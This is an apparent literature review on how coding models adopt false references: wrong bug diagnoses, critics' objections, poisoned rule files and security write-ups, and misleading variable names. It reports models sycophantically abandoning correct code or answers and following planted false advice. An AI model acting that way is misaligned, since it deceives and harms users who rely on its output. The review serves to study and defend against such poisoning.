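One of the problems is to write a program that reads a grid of ones and zeros and names the shape on it, from A to G. The buggy program checks for one shape at a time. Each check should return `True` if its shape is absent, so that the program moves on to the next. The check for F has no `return True`, so Python returns `None`, which counts as false, and the program never checks for G.

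With the correct diagnosis, Qwen3-Coder's program passed all 24 tests. The wrong diagnosis placed the error in the check for D and included an instruction to rework its indexing, and the resulting program ended in an error on all 24. Jaiswal and colleagues present this as obedience. But the code they print from that program is a new table of patterns for all seven shapes, which the diagnosis may have prompted but did not call for.

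A second problem gives clearer evidence of deference. The program follows a path through a grid and crashes because the method name `to_back` is misspelled as `to_backt`. The wrong diagnosis placed the error in the code that handles right turns and included an instruction to add 2 to a coordinate instead of subtracting 2. Qwen3-Coder made that change, which only the diagnosis suggested. Its program passed 5 of 99 tests, compared with 30 when the model had the correct diagnosis or none.

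This second case doesn't affect the McNemar test, since Qwen3-Coder failed the problem with both diagnoses. Pass counts can therefore miss deference and include failures with other causes. An adoption rate, here the share of programs that contain the ordered change, would have measured deference directly.

### Repeated repair

Jaiswal and colleagues then asked whether failing tests would eventually make the models resist the wrong diagnoses. They gave each model up to five more attempts at the problems where the wrong diagnosis had left a program failing more tests than the original did. Before each attempt, GPT-5.1 Codex wrote a new wrong diagnosis based on the current code, and the model being tested saw it along with a test its program had just failed. The rate at which models passed every test stayed flat across the five attempts.

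The paper calls the remaining cases obedient, but its scoring doesn't check whether the model obeyed. Any program that still fails after the fifth attempt counts as obedient, as does any attempt that runs out of tokens. In one such case, Qwen3-Coder kept a line that flips a sign, although the diagnosis said to delete it. In another, it followed a supposedly wrong instruction to remove a hard-coded special case, and the number of tests passed rose from 25 to 90 out of 103.

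In the last stage, the models had five attempts to repair the damaged programs using only failing tests. They failed to repair most of them. When models used the same procedure on the original buggy programs, most of the successful repairs came within two attempts. Jaiswal and colleagues conclude that obedience had caused irrecoverable damage, and that the two stages differed only in the starting code.

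The problems also differed, because the last stage included only those that a model had already failed repeatedly, which are probably harder than average. A fair comparison would start the same problems from both the original and the damaged code. "Irrecoverable" is also a strong word for code that a developer can restore from version control. In one case, Qwen3-Coder ran out of tokens and left an empty file, then solved the problem from there in three attempts.

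Extra reasoning didn't help the models repair code by themselves, and it made the results worse for most of them. Much of the decline occurred because each call was limited to 5,000 tokens, and some models reached the limit while still reasoning. A response that ended before producing code counted as an error on every test. The limit doesn't explain the result for GPT-5.3 Codex, which kept producing code and still gained little.

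That comparison tested self-guided repair, so it doesn't show whether reasoning helps a model reject a wrong diagnosis. In the main experiment, GPT-5.3 Codex ran with low reasoning effort and the other four models with none. It was the most resistant of the five, which could be due to the reasoning or to another difference between the models.

### Accepting a critic's objections

A critic can catch an error in the reference that the writer missed, but the code improves only if the writer accepts the objection. A writer that accepts objections too readily will also adopt the critic's mistakes.

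The most detailed figures on how often models accept objections come from data cleaning. In *When Helping Hurts and How to Fix It*, Parmar, Mehta and colleagues (2026) had a writer plan operations on a messy table, such as standardising dates or removing duplicates. A critic challenged the plan and the writer revised it, for up to three rounds. When the critic was told to challenge every claim, Claude 4 Sonnet, as the writer, accepted 95.3% of the objections. It added operations as a result, and 51.9% of these had no basis in the data.

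Qwen3 235B accepted only about 60% of objections. The next table shows the share of each model's operations that referred to existing columns.

| Set-up | Claude 4 Sonnet | Qwen3 235B |
|---|---|---|
| No critic | 81.4% | 90.7% |
| Critic that cannot run code | 74.3% | 79.3% |
| Critic that can run code | 81.7% | 93.0% |
| Critic that can run code, and writer that requires evidence | 86.7% | – |

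When the critic could run Python queries on the table, the harm disappeared for both models. Claude did better than it had without a critic only when it was also told to ignore objections that didn't cite specific evidence. Running code wasn't enough by itself, because Claude scored slightly below its baseline when it used the same tool to check its own plan.

Parmar and colleagues attribute much of the damage to Claude's tendency to agree. That can't be the whole explanation, because Qwen accepted far fewer objections and its score fell further with the critic that couldn't run code. The measure also exaggerates the practical harm. In an earlier comparison, Claude's finished tables were 89.9% accurate with a critic and 89.4% accurate without one. The software that carried out the plans skipped any operation it couldn't run, which may have limited the damage.

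### Which objections to accept

Parmar and colleagues give a condition for when a critic improves the output:

(1 − p_g) · p_c · p_r > p_g · (1 − p_c)

Here p_g is the share of the writer's work that is already right, p_c is the chance that the critic judges an item correctly, and p_r is the chance that the writer's repair works when the critic has found a real error. The left side is the share of items that the critic's objections fix, and the right side is the share they break.

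Suppose a writer produces 100 password functions, of which 80 are secure. The critic judges each one correctly 70% of the time, so it raises 14 valid objections and 24 false ones. Half of the repairs to insecure functions work, and each false objection the writer accepts breaks a secure function. A writer that accepts every objection fixes 7 functions and breaks 24, which leaves 63 secure.

If the writer instead accepts 60% of the objections at random, it fixes about 4 and breaks about 14, leaving 70, fewer than the 80 it would keep by ignoring the critic. Accepting fewer objections without distinguishing valid from false ones reduces the loss from this critic but never produces a gain. But if the writer accepts 90% of the valid objections and 10% of the false ones, it fixes about 6, breaks about 2 and ends with 84.

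This may be why requiring evidence helped Claude. With the critic that couldn't run code, the requirement cut Claude's acceptance rate to 60.3%, almost the same as Qwen's, but it mostly removed objections without evidence.

Parmar and colleagues report that their condition predicted the direction of the critic's effect in all nine kinds of task they tried. This result is less impressive because they rated the critic's accuracy on each task only as "high" or "low" when making the predictions.

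The same trade-off appears in code review. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 review their own and each other's solutions to 116 programming-contest problems. The reviewer couldn't run any code, and it returned a final program instead of comments. The original writer couldn't reject changes, so every objection took effect.

| Writer | Reviewer | Passed before review | Passed after review | Fixed | Broken |
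|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.7 | 83 | 104 | 26 | 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 83 | 98 | 21 | 6 |
| Opus 4.7 | Opus 4.7 | 106 | 106 | 3 | 3 |
| Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 106 | 96 | 3 | 13 |

Opus's drafts included only 10 failing programs and 106 working ones. GPT-5.5's review repaired three of the failing programs but broke 13 of the working ones. Its review did much more good on its own drafts, because 33 of those programs needed fixing. Letting Opus refuse changes might have saved some of the 13, but only if it could tell the harmful changes from the three repairs.

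### Copying code from a critic

When a critic suggests code, an agent can accept the advice very easily. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) paired coding agents with a critic that commented on their progress every five or ten steps. They tried two prompts with Claude Opus 4.6 as the critic. One allowed detailed advice, including exact commands and code, and the other allowed only general guidance about what to do next.

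When the critic gave detailed advice every five steps, at least 30% of the lines in the final patch came directly from the critic in 23 of 50 tasks, compared with one task when it gave general guidance. The detailed advice also led to more solved tasks, 32 compared with 22. The line counts may slightly overstate copying, because a short fix can have only one natural form, which the agent might have written anyway.

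Copying worked well here because Opus 4.6 was much better at programming than some of the agents it advised. Qwen3-32B, for example, solved 8.8% of the full set of 500 tasks alone and 26.8% with general guidance from Opus. But when Opus offered several possible fixes without choosing one, agents sometimes picked a wrong one and confidently based a patch on it.

Advice from a weaker model can make a stronger coding agent perform worse. GPT-OSS-120B solved 20.4% of tasks without advice but only 16.8% with advice from an untrained 4-billion-parameter Qwen model, which also made it less likely to edit a relevant file. After Gandhi and colleagues trained the Qwen model to give general guidance, the same agent solved 34.8%. The untrained model's advice slightly helped most of the other agents, so a model's size alone doesn't determine whether its advice is useful.

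None of these experiments gave the critic a faulty reference. The copying rates suggest that if a critic like Opus copied MD5 from a poisoned rule file into its advice, the MD5 code would often reach the final patch, even if the writer had never seen the file.

### Complaints without good evidence

Some models change correct answers even when a critic gives them no reason to. Ming, Ke and colleagues (2025) tested this with question answering in *Helpful Agent Meets Deceptive Judge*. A critic always objected to the model's first answer, and the model was told to revise only if the objection was justified. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 96.5% to 76.0% when the critic objected without giving a reason, and to 54.6% when the critic cited invented studies.

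GPT-4o corrected 58% of its initial mistakes in that last condition, but it had made few. Judging by these figures, it abandoned about 45% of its correct answers. The reasoning model o4-mini's accuracy dropped only from 97.6% to 95.4%. Its accuracy fell further on harder questions, by 10.6 to 14.4 points on graduate-level science when a critic attacked only correct answers.

Better critics were also more persuasive when they invented evidence. Qwen2.5 32B's accuracy fell from 95.3% to 68.0% when it served as its own critic and invented evidence, and to 60.4% when GPT-4.1 was the critic. A writer therefore can't safely assume that a well-argued objection is correct, but if the objection is about code, the writer can often check it by running a test.

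Models do not always use that advantage. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* cites research in which agents doing six kinds of task, including coding, were told that work was faulty when it had already passed verification, and damaged it. This may be because models tend to accept the premise of a request, so an agent told to fix a bug acts as if there is one.

Recent models still have this problem, though less severely. *Thinking-in-Bets at Test Time Reduces Sycophantic Revisions in LLM Agents* (Bui, 2026) tested five Gemini models on code patches that met a requirement but then drew mistaken criticism. The models gave up a correct result at rates ranging from 28.4% (Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite) to 8.9% (Gemini 4.0 Argon, the newest).

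Bui reduced these rates to nearly zero by having the model privately record its main claims about the code, the checks that supported each one and how confident it was before it read the user's reply. If the user then complained vaguely about something the model had already verified, the model kept the code and asked which case had failed. If the complaint was specific, the model checked the reported failure before changing anything.

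Writing the same record after reading the complaint gave very little of the benefit of writing it beforehand, which suggests that the complaint had already affected how the model evaluated its own evidence. The early record also keeps the model's earlier judgement in view when it decides whether to edit, which the separate classification call in the bug-repair experiment could not do.

Telling a model to stand firm worked less well, because it then rejected valid corrections too. In a small set of 20 report reviews, the record cut the rate of mistaken reversals from 100% to 33.3% for Gemini 3.5 Flash but raised it from zero to 6.7% for Gemini 4.0 Argon.

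## What decides whether the model can reject a false reference

To reject a claim for a good reason, a model needs something to check it against. This can be evidence in the prompt or workspace, such as source code, test results or a second document, or it can be the model's own prior knowledge of code. If neither bears on the claim, the model can only guess, ask or look further.

Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, sort claims into three levels on this basis. Let c be a claim, S the material the model can see, and K the knowledge it gained in training. The level L(c; S, K) is:

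- 1 if S is enough to confirm or refute c
- 2 if S is not enough, but K supports a reliable judgement about c
- 3 if neither is enough

Models should reject false claims at level 1, disagree with each other at level 2, and adopt false claims at level 3.

Suppose a rule file contains three false claims about passwords. The first is that the project's `save_password` function already adds a salt. The model can read that function, so the claim is at level 1. The second is that plain MD5 is safe for passwords. Nothing in the project settles this, but a model with a sound prior can recognize that it's false, so the claim is at level 2. The third is that a separate login server applies a slow hash to whatever it receives. If the model can't see the server's code, the claim is at level 3. Adding that code to the workspace would move the claim to level 1, so the level depends on the situation as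 well as the claim.

### The evidence for the three levels

Park and colleagues studied security agents, which look for flaws in software and work out how an attacker could use them. The agents could search 8,651 write-ups by security researchers. In each test, the experimenters added a false write-up that would lead the agent away from the real flaw, and recorded whether the agent adopted the false claim in its strategy.

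The experiments began with 11 practice challenges from a Korean training site, which have little competing material in English. Claude Opus 4 and Opus 4.6 both rejected some of the false claims and both adopted others, while some misled only Opus 4. GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro each adopted the false claim in all nine challenges that the paper lists for them, where no correct write-up was available to compete with it.

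The next tests gave Opus 4.6 false claims about 11 real vulnerabilities. Three were well-documented flaws in Log4j, Jenkins and Spring, and the model adopted none of the false claims about them. The other eight became public after its training data ended. The model adopted the false claims about seven of these, including vulnerabilities in SharePoint, OpenSSL and the automation tool n8n.

The exception was a flaw in the Redis database. An earlier model generation had accepted the false claim about it, but Opus 4.6 rejected it, citing specific facts about how Redis isolates scripts. Both models had the same evidence, so the difference came from their own knowledge. Park and colleagues expect better models to reject more claims this way, but point out that no amount of training can teach a model how a particular system it has never seen behaves.

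### Levels assigned after the fact

This pattern arises partly because Park and colleagues based the levels of the recent vulnerabilities in part on whether Opus 4.6 had adopted the claim. They put Redis in level 2 because Opus 4.6 rejected the claim about it. If the model had adopted that claim too, Redis would have gone into level 3, and the adoption rate there would still have been 100%. The rule therefore describes these results but has not yet predicted any. Testing it would require assigning the levels before running the model, ideally without knowing which models would take part.

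The model adopted the false claim for none of the three old vulnerabilities but for seven of the eight recent ones, and this contrast doesn't depend on the levels. However, each vulnerability had its own false claim, and some may have been more convincing than others. The paper also reports each vulnerability's adoption rate only as 0% or 100%, without the number of runs.

The Log4j case does support one part of the argument, that a claim's subject seems to matter less than whether the model already knows the answer. The false claim was about a protection in the Java runtime, outside the program's own code. Park and colleagues found that claims about outside software were the hardest to reject, yet Opus 4.6 rejected this one.

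### Evidence the model doesn't use

The rule treats a claim as checkable if the evidence is available, so it doesn't account for whether the model looks at that evidence. The wrong diagnoses used by Jaiswal and colleagues and the false assurances used by Liu and Gao were all level 1 claims because the prompt included the code that refuted them, but models often acted on them anyway.

One of the practice challenges shows the same thing. When Park and colleagues put the false write-up directly into the prompt, all the models they tried adopted its claim about the database SQLite. An agent that found the write-up by searching and then worked through the challenge with its tools rejected the claim after coming across code that contradicted it. The direct test also included the challenge's files, so the models there may have had the contradicting code too.

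The boundary of level 3 also depends on how much effort the agent puts into checking. None of the agents tried to find out which version of a component was in use or tested its behavior with a small experiment. One false claim that survived the full test was about how a standard C library reads network addresses written in hexadecimal. A few lines of code could test this claim on a machine with the same library.

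Coding agents can be slow to look for the correct information even when it is in a nearby folder. In *When Instruction Files Go Stale*, Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues (2026) studied three real, outdated instruction files, using two models and 732 runs. One file gave a command for running tests in a folder that had since moved. Agents ran the old command in 78 of 80 runs. In 19 of the 40 runs with Claude Sonnet 5.5, the agent's first check of its repair ran no tests.

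The agents recovered within a few steps, and nearly every run ended with a correct repair, though no agent corrected the instruction file. Trying a documented command first is sensible when a wrong command fails visibly. It wouldn't help with the MD5 rule, because MD5 code runs without error.

The order in which an agent reads things can also decide the outcome. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) describes a task in which a teammate wrongly blamed a failed build on a software upgrade, and a poisoned rule file contained an instruction to restore the old version. A security record in the workspace showed that the upgrade had fixed a critical flaw. Grok-4.5 was given the same false claim in two agent programs. In Claude Code, it read the available evidence first and changed nothing. In OpenCode, it committed to restoring the old version before it had retrieved the record. This is one selected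 pair of runs, so it doesn't show how often order matters.

### Asking for a check

If models overlook evidence, telling them to check might help. Park and colleagues told the agent to separate claims it could verify using the available files from claims it could not. They tried this on five challenges where the agent had always adopted the false claim. Adoption fell to 0% in four of them and to about 0% in the fifth. The agent marked the claims as unsupported and went back to a strategy based on the source code.

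All five claims were false, though, so the test doesn't show whether the agent would also reject correct documentation about software it can't inspect. For the prompt to work, the agent also needs another way to find out what is true. Park and colleagues note that labelling a claim as unverified doesn't provide the correct answer.

In *FutureBench*, Lai and Huang (2026) tested a checking prompt with both true and false passages. For each of 3,629 questions about recent events, they wrote a short news-style passage supporting the right answer and another supporting a wrong one. In the baseline prompt, they told the model to give whichever answer it believed. In a second prompt, called Verify, they told it to check that the passage was sufficient, relevant and consistent, and to base its decision primarily on the passage.

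For events before its training cutoff, GPT-5.1 gave the false answer in 42.7% of cases with the baseline prompt and 74.8% with Verify. Verify also lowered its accuracy with true passages from 92.3% to 62.5%, almost entirely because it declined to answer more often. The four other models tested on these events also gave more false answers and fewer correct ones with Verify.

The harm probably came from telling the model to prefer the passage. On 902 later questions, o4-mini adopted 82.3% of false answers with the baseline prompt, 97.3% when told to prefer the passage without checking it, and 95.6% with Verify. Checking helped slightly, but not enough to offset the instruction to prefer the passage. The prompts also differ in other wording, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of either instruction.

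The two checking prompts also differ in what the model has to check. A fluent false article can pass the test in Verify because it can be sufficient, relevant and consistent. Park and colleagues instead had the agent compare each claim with files that the write-up's author didn't control.

### How confident the model is

When the workspace contains no evidence, the outcome depends on how firm the model's coding prior is. The standard early study of prior strength, *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024), asked six models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus, 1,294 factual questions on subjects such as drug doses and Olympic records. It then gave the models a document with the answer changed by varying amounts.

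When the model's own answer was right and the document was wrong, GPT-4o followed the document 60.8% of the time and Claude Opus 31.3%. Both followed a correct document about 90% of the time when their own answer was wrong, so Claude's greater resistance to wrong documents didn't come from ignoring documents in general.

Wu and colleagues measured a model's confidence as the probability it gave to the words of its own answer before it saw the document. The more confident the model was, the less often it followed the document. The fitted slopes ranged from −0.1 to −0.45, depending on the subject and model. At −0.45, a model that is 90% sure of its answer would follow the document 18 percentage points less often than one that is 50% sure.

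Models were also more likely to reject implausible changes. Without a document, GPT-4o gave the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, as 20 mg, when the correct answer was 30 mg. It rejected documents that gave 3, 12 or 300 mg but accepted both the correct 30 mg and a false 45 mg. Checking plausibility helps a model reject false references, but it misses errors that are close enough to what the model expects.

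Wu and colleagues then used confidence to choose between the two answers. They ranked the model's probability for its own answer among all its unaided answers, ranked its probability for the document-based answer in the same way, and kept the answer with the higher rank. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%, but their measure of wrongly ignoring correct documents also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%. When a model's coding knowledge is outdated, wrongly ignoring correct documents is the mistake that leads it to use a removed function.

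The more recent *FutureBench* also tests this, because Lai and Huang asked every question both with and without a passage. The table shows how often models gave the false answer with the baseline prompt.

| Model | Events after training cutoff | Events before cutoff, answer unknown | Events before cutoff, answer known |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 92.0% | 76.4% | 33.1% |
| o4-mini | 80.5% | 53.8% | 21.9% |
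| DeepSeek-V3 | 93.4% | 91.6% | 63.2% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 88.8% | 92.8% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 94.1% | 94.0% | 74.1% |

Knowing the answer helped every model, but three of the five still gave the false answer most of the time on questions they had answered correctly without the passage. The baseline prompt told them that the passage might be wrong, so they weren't following an instruction to trust it. Some of the "known" answers may have been lucky guesses, because Lai and Huang asked each question only once without a passage.

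A stronger warning helped mainly when the model already knew the answer. When GPT-5.1 was told that the passage might be deliberately misleading and that its own knowledge took precedence, its rate of false answers on questions it knew fell to 12.9%. With the stronger warning, o4-mini still gave the false answer to 75.2% of the 902 later questions.

These are all factual questions with short answers, and models may behave differently on code. Larger Llama models, for example, followed invented deprecation notices more often than small ones. A model's firm belief also matters less when the task is only to restate the input. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) found that text written from false data scored just 0.05 points lower on a five-point scale than text written from true data. The gap was three to four times larger when a different model judged the text.

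### A second source

Another document can supply the information a model needs to reject a false reference. Park and colleagues report that retrieving several write-ups considerably reduced adoption of the false one when a correct one was among them, but they give no figures. Retrieving more write-ups did little when none contradicted the false one, which is likely in the first days after someone discloses a flaw.

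When Wu and colleagues added four related documents to the altered one in *ClashEval*, GPT-4o's rate of following the false answer fell from 58.2% to 38.3%, and Claude Opus's fell from 28.7% to 23.7%. But Claude's rate of following correct documents also fell, from 90.1% to 77.8%, so some of the protection may have come from the model failing to find the relevant document among the others.

A second source can also strengthen a mistaken belief. *Adaptive Chameleon or Stubborn Sloth*, an early study of the same problem, found that models readily accepted a single coherent document that contradicted their knowledge. When one document agreed with the model and another didn't, they strongly favoured the one that agreed. This helps when the model's knowledge is correct. But if a model remembers an old version of a library, a search that returns both the current documentation and an old tutorial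 could make it more likely to use the old version than a search that returns only the current documentation.

### When the prior is a bug

Training code contains many mistakes, so the code a model is most likely to write can be a known bug. Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues (2026), in *Model See, Model Do?*, tested this with 16,899 one-line bugs from Java projects and the developers' later fixes. They gave small open models (StarCoder2 in three sizes, Mellum-4B and SmolLM3) the code before each bug and had them write what came next, five times per case. This directly measures the models' coding prior.

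All the models reproduced the bug more often than the fix. The researchers also searched the main training collection for the buggy and fixed versions of the line, and found neither in 67% of cases. The models reproduced bugs most often when the collection contained only the buggy version, but they still reproduced the bug more often than the fix when it contained only the fixed version. The three sizes of StarCoder2 behaved similarly.

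This overstates how often models prefer bugs in general. In every case, a programmer had made a mistake that looked natural enough to enter the project, and the preceding code may have made it look that way. The test also counted only exact matches, so a correct line written differently counted as neither bug nor fix.

One measure of a model's preference between the buggy and fixed versions of a line compares the least likely token in each and picks the version where that token is more probable. By this measure, StarCoder2 7B favoured the fix in 68% of cases where only the fix was in the training collection, and in 78% where only the bug was. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that the model in some sense knows the fix should be more probable, even though it often writes the bug.

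That reading is doubtful. If the measure reflected knowledge of the fix, it should favour the fix more when the model has seen it, but it favours it less. Perplexity, which takes the whole line into account, shows the expected pattern. By that measure, the model preferred the fix in 62% of cases when only the fix was in the collection and 44% when only the bug was. In many of these cases, the model may have no hidden correct answer to recover.

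The problem was worse for some kinds of bug, such as wrong numbers, where Mellum-4B tended to prefer whichever version was in its training data. When the data contained only the fix, the model preferred the fix in 87 cases and the bug in 31, by a measure based on the average probability of a line's tokens. When the data contained only the bug, it preferred the fix in 56 cases and the bug in 102. A model that had learned the wrong number would struggle to notice the same error in a reference, such as too few rounds for a slow password hash. The models tested are small, and nobody appears to have repeated the experiment on a leading model from 2026.

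### Blatant and subtle errors

An error that fits the model's expectations is hard to reject even when the model knows the correct answer. This may be why many of the judges that Lee and colleagues tested applied a plausible false answer key more readily than a random one. Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026), in *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, found a similar pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. They chose health, economics and psychology questions that all five of their models usually answered correctly, then gave the models documents supporting a wrong answer as part of tasks such as drafting a leaflet.

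Models almost always pointed out the problem when the false claim was very implausible, but did so only about 25% of the time when it was very plausible. The models themselves rated plausibility, and experts might rate it differently. In a multiple-choice version, models that mentioned the conflict were much more likely to keep their own answer, but Gemini and Qwen sometimes mentioned it and still chose the false answer.

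Subtle errors are even harder for automatic filters to catch. In *Trustworthy RAG*, Giri, Hasan and colleagues (2026) built a checker for a coding assistant that looks up security advice. The advice consisted of 40 rules on topics such as password hashing and database queries, and they altered 12 of the rules in each test. The checker, which is separate from the model that answers the developer, looks for suspicious phrases and formatting and uses a small language model to detect contradictions within and between documents.

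The checker combines its results into a score:

T = 0.4F + 0.35C + 0.25(1 − P)

F measures how well the documents support the assistant's answer, C measures how well they agree with each other, and P estimates how likely it is that someone has tampered with them. P can lower the score T by at most 0.25, so the checker also multiplies T by a penalty when P exceeds 0.7. A final score below 0.5 raises an alarm. For example, if T is 0.59 and P is 0.9, the penalty is 0.733 and the final score is 0.43, which raises an alarm.

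The table gives the results as counts, which follow from the paper's percentages. Each test also included 68 cases with sound rules.

| Change to the rule | Altered rules caught, out of 12 | False alarms, out of 68 |
|---|---|---|
| An added order to do something unsafe | 12 | 2 |
| A swapped name or number | 7 | 17 |
| An added contradiction | 0 | 0 |
| A weakening phrase | 0 | 0 |

For the password rule, an added order might be "CORRECTION: always use MD5", while a weakening phrase might make a fast hash acceptable for small internal systems. These examples are invented, but they show why the checker finds the added order and misses the weakening phrase. The order has a recognizable form, whereas the weaker rule reads like ordinary advice. The checker caught seven swaps but raised more false alarms than that, so a checker that never raised an alarm would have been right more often overall.

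Another weakness of the score is that F rises when the assistant's answer agrees with the documents, so an assistant that repeats a poisoned rule can score higher than one that overrides it.

A capable code model might do better than the checker on the weakened rules, because it has prior knowledge of password hashing and the checker has no comparable knowledge of security. Giri and colleagues measured only whether the checker raised an alarm, not whether the assistant adopted the bad advice or whether the resulting code was insecure.

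## How labels, wording and sanitisation change the result

The same faulty reference can mislead a model in one prompt and not in another, because the surrounding words differ. With the MD5 rule file, an experimenter could change four things and leave the error as it is:

- the authority label, from "ground truth" to "unverified notes"
- warnings, by telling the model to check each rule before using it
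- the task framing, by asking for a translation of an existing MD5 function instead of new password storage
- cues that give the error away, such as a file name containing "insecure"

Many experiments change two or more of these at once, which makes it hard to tell which one mattered.

### Wrong names in scrambled code

In *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation*, Guzmán Lorenzo (2026) tested warnings and task framing separately on two JavaScript programs. One simulates points that repel each other while springs hold them together, and the other finds a route across a grid.

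Guzmán Lorenzo first gave some variables misleading names. `repulsion`, the strength of the push, became `attraction`, and `damping`, which slows the points down, became `amplification`. An obfuscator then scrambled the order of the steps and moved the names into an encoded table. The model had to deobfuscate the program, or turn it back into readable code. The decoded names act as the reference because they look like the original programmer's words, but the arithmetic shows that they are wrong.

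The main experiment had 192 runs, 183 with Claude Opus 4.6 and nine with Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus decoded the wrong names and kept them in all eight baseline runs for the simulation and all five for the route finder. Yet it seemed to understand the code. In 15 of the 17 runs checked for this, its answer also described the operation correctly, for instance with the comment "Repulsion force strength" beside a variable called `attraction`.

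When the code was readable from the start, Opus corrected the misleading names by using the signs in the arithmetic and the structure of the objects. This evidence is limited because it comes from a few single exploratory runs in Claude Code, where the model had tools. The tools probably don't explain the difference, because the model also kept the wrong names in an exploratory run on obfuscated code in Claude Code.

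Warnings made no visible difference. Guzmán Lorenzo tried four prompts on the simulation, three times each. The first only asked for deobfuscation, the second also asked the model to verify the names, and the third asked it to verify that each name matched the mathematics. The fourth warned that the table might contain adversarial names and told the model to cross-check them against the algorithm. The wrong names stayed in all 12 runs, although the model spent longer on the checking prompts (about 53 seconds versus 37).

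The abstract counts all 12 runs as failures of verification instructions, but three of them had no such instruction. The other nine all failed, which makes a large benefit from the instructions unlikely, but a true failure rate of 80% would still produce nine failures out of nine about 13% of the time.

Changing the task had a much larger effect. The table shows how many of five runs on the simulation had each name in their code.

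| Request | `attraction` (wrong) | `repulsion` (right) | `amplification` (wrong) | `damping` (right) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deobfuscate this | 5 | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Rewrite with correct names | 4 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Write a fresh implementation | 1 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

On the route finder, asking the model to write the program afresh removed the wrong names from all five runs. The new programs kept the parts of the algorithm that Guzmán Lorenzo checked, including the force laws and numerical settings, so the model hadn't simply switched to a different algorithm.

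The differences are large, but the counts are small. Fisher's exact test gives a p-value of 0.048 for the fall from five to one and 0.008 for the fall from five to zero. The middle row is hard to interpret because the scoring program searched whole blocks of code, so it might have counted a comment such as "formerly `attraction`" as keeping the wrong name.

The request to write from scratch also changed more than the framing. As Guzmán Lorenzo acknowledges, the model no longer had to preserve the original's wording. The request seems to have included the program's subject too, which could have suggested the usual vocabulary.

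Keeping the name `attraction` isn't clearly a mistake. The source code contained that name, so a faithful reconstruction would include it, just as a faithful translation of an MD5 function would still use MD5. This argument is weaker for the prompt that explicitly asked for names matching the mathematics.

### Absurd names survive too

GPT-4o rejected wildly wrong drug doses more often than slightly wrong ones. Guzmán Lorenzo tested whether absurd names are also easier to reject than plausible ones. The test replaced `repulsion` with `combustion`, which has as many letters as `attraction` but is unrelated to the operation, and `amplification` with `communication`. The absurd names survived in five out of five runs, whether they replaced two names or the whole set. On the route finder, `invoice` also survived in five out of five runs as the name for a distance estimate.

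When a full set of engineering terms replaced the original names, such as `inductance` for `repulsion`, the model corrected them in all five runs. Guzmán Lorenzo suggests that the model processes the names as a group, so it detects a mismatch when they clearly belong to another subject but not when they are a random mixture. The results for other coherent vocabularies fit this explanation less well. The model kept the finance term `yield` in three of five runs. Among terms from game development, it kept `velocity` in six of eight runs and `acceleration` in none.

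A model can omit a wrong name without having rejected it. Under the heaviest obfuscation, `amplification` disappeared from all six runs, but the encoding had split it into pieces, so the model may never have recovered the word.

The study is small, with three to six runs in most conditions. One author designed the programs, ran the tests and scored the comments while knowing which names were wrong. That author also runs a website that uses the technique. Nearly all the runs used one model, and none used a model from another company. It is also unclear how far the result extends to errors like MD5, because a misleading variable name doesn't change what a program does, and a model might guard more carefully against an error that does.

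### Why a request to check sometimes works

A checking instruction worked much better for Park and colleagues, who told security agents to sort claims by whether the available files could verify them. Adoption of five false claims fell to almost zero. Opus also had the evidence it needed, because the prompt included the arithmetic, so a lack of evidence can't explain why checking failed there.

What happens after the check may matter more. The security agents changed their strategy after marking the false claims as unsupported. Opus could describe an operation correctly in a comment and still use the decoded name, because the prompt did not make the name depend on the check.

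The code audits by Liu and Gao support this explanation. DeepSeek's chat model disputed false assurances in only 28% of its audit answers. When a separate call asked it to check every claim against the code, it refuted 76% of the false assurances and only 2% of the true ones. The 28% figure counts answers and the 76% figure counts claims, but the gap is large, which indicates that the model could do the check but usually didn't during the audits.

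When Liu and Gao printed the relevant line of code beside each note, the model still didn't use the contradiction. In their development tests, accuracy under false assurances rose by 13 points when the auditor saw a list of the claims that a separate check had refuted, but by only 6 points when they removed those claims without telling it. Telling the auditor that a claim is false seems to help more than removing the claim.

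Even a separate check can fail to change the code. Guzmán Lorenzo gave readable versions of the deobfuscated simulation to fresh instances of Opus and Haiku and asked them to verify each name. Each model flagged wrong names in two of three runs, but neither fully corrected the code in any run. This result also casts some doubt on how reliably Opus corrects names in readable code.

A check works best when it supplies the right answer. In *Does a Tool Result Carry More Authority Than Plain Text?*, Bronder (2026) planted a colour code for a named item in the conversation, then asked Claude Opus 5 for the item's code. When the model had a tool that could look up the true code, it used it in all 144 conversations and adopted none of the 96 false codes. This task is far easier than deobfuscation, where the model had to work out a better name on its own.

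Other successful instructions also specified what to do next. GPT-5 almost stopped passing flawed tests when instructed to stop and explain the flaw, and a list of specific checks helped models use new documentation. But an instruction to grade only by the answer key removed less than half of GPT-4o's gap with random false keys.

No study appears to have compared these instructions on the same task, so the explanation is tentative. One test would be to have Opus list each decoded name, the operation it refers to and whether the two match, and then write the program from that list.

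### Framing in translation and security review

*Beyond Source Code* (2026), a study of translating C programs into Rust, also found that models copy more of a program's design when they work from its code. C programs often use −1 to mean "no result", whereas Rust has a dedicated type for this. Models switched to that type in 1.3% of translations from code alone, 45.5% of those from code and a written specification, and 58.7% of those from the specification alone.

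Translations from code alone were correct most often, at 98.6%, so a developer who asks for a fresh implementation to escape an old error risks adding new ones. The comparison also changed what the models could see, whereas Guzmán Lorenzo left the obfuscated program in the prompt and changed only the request.

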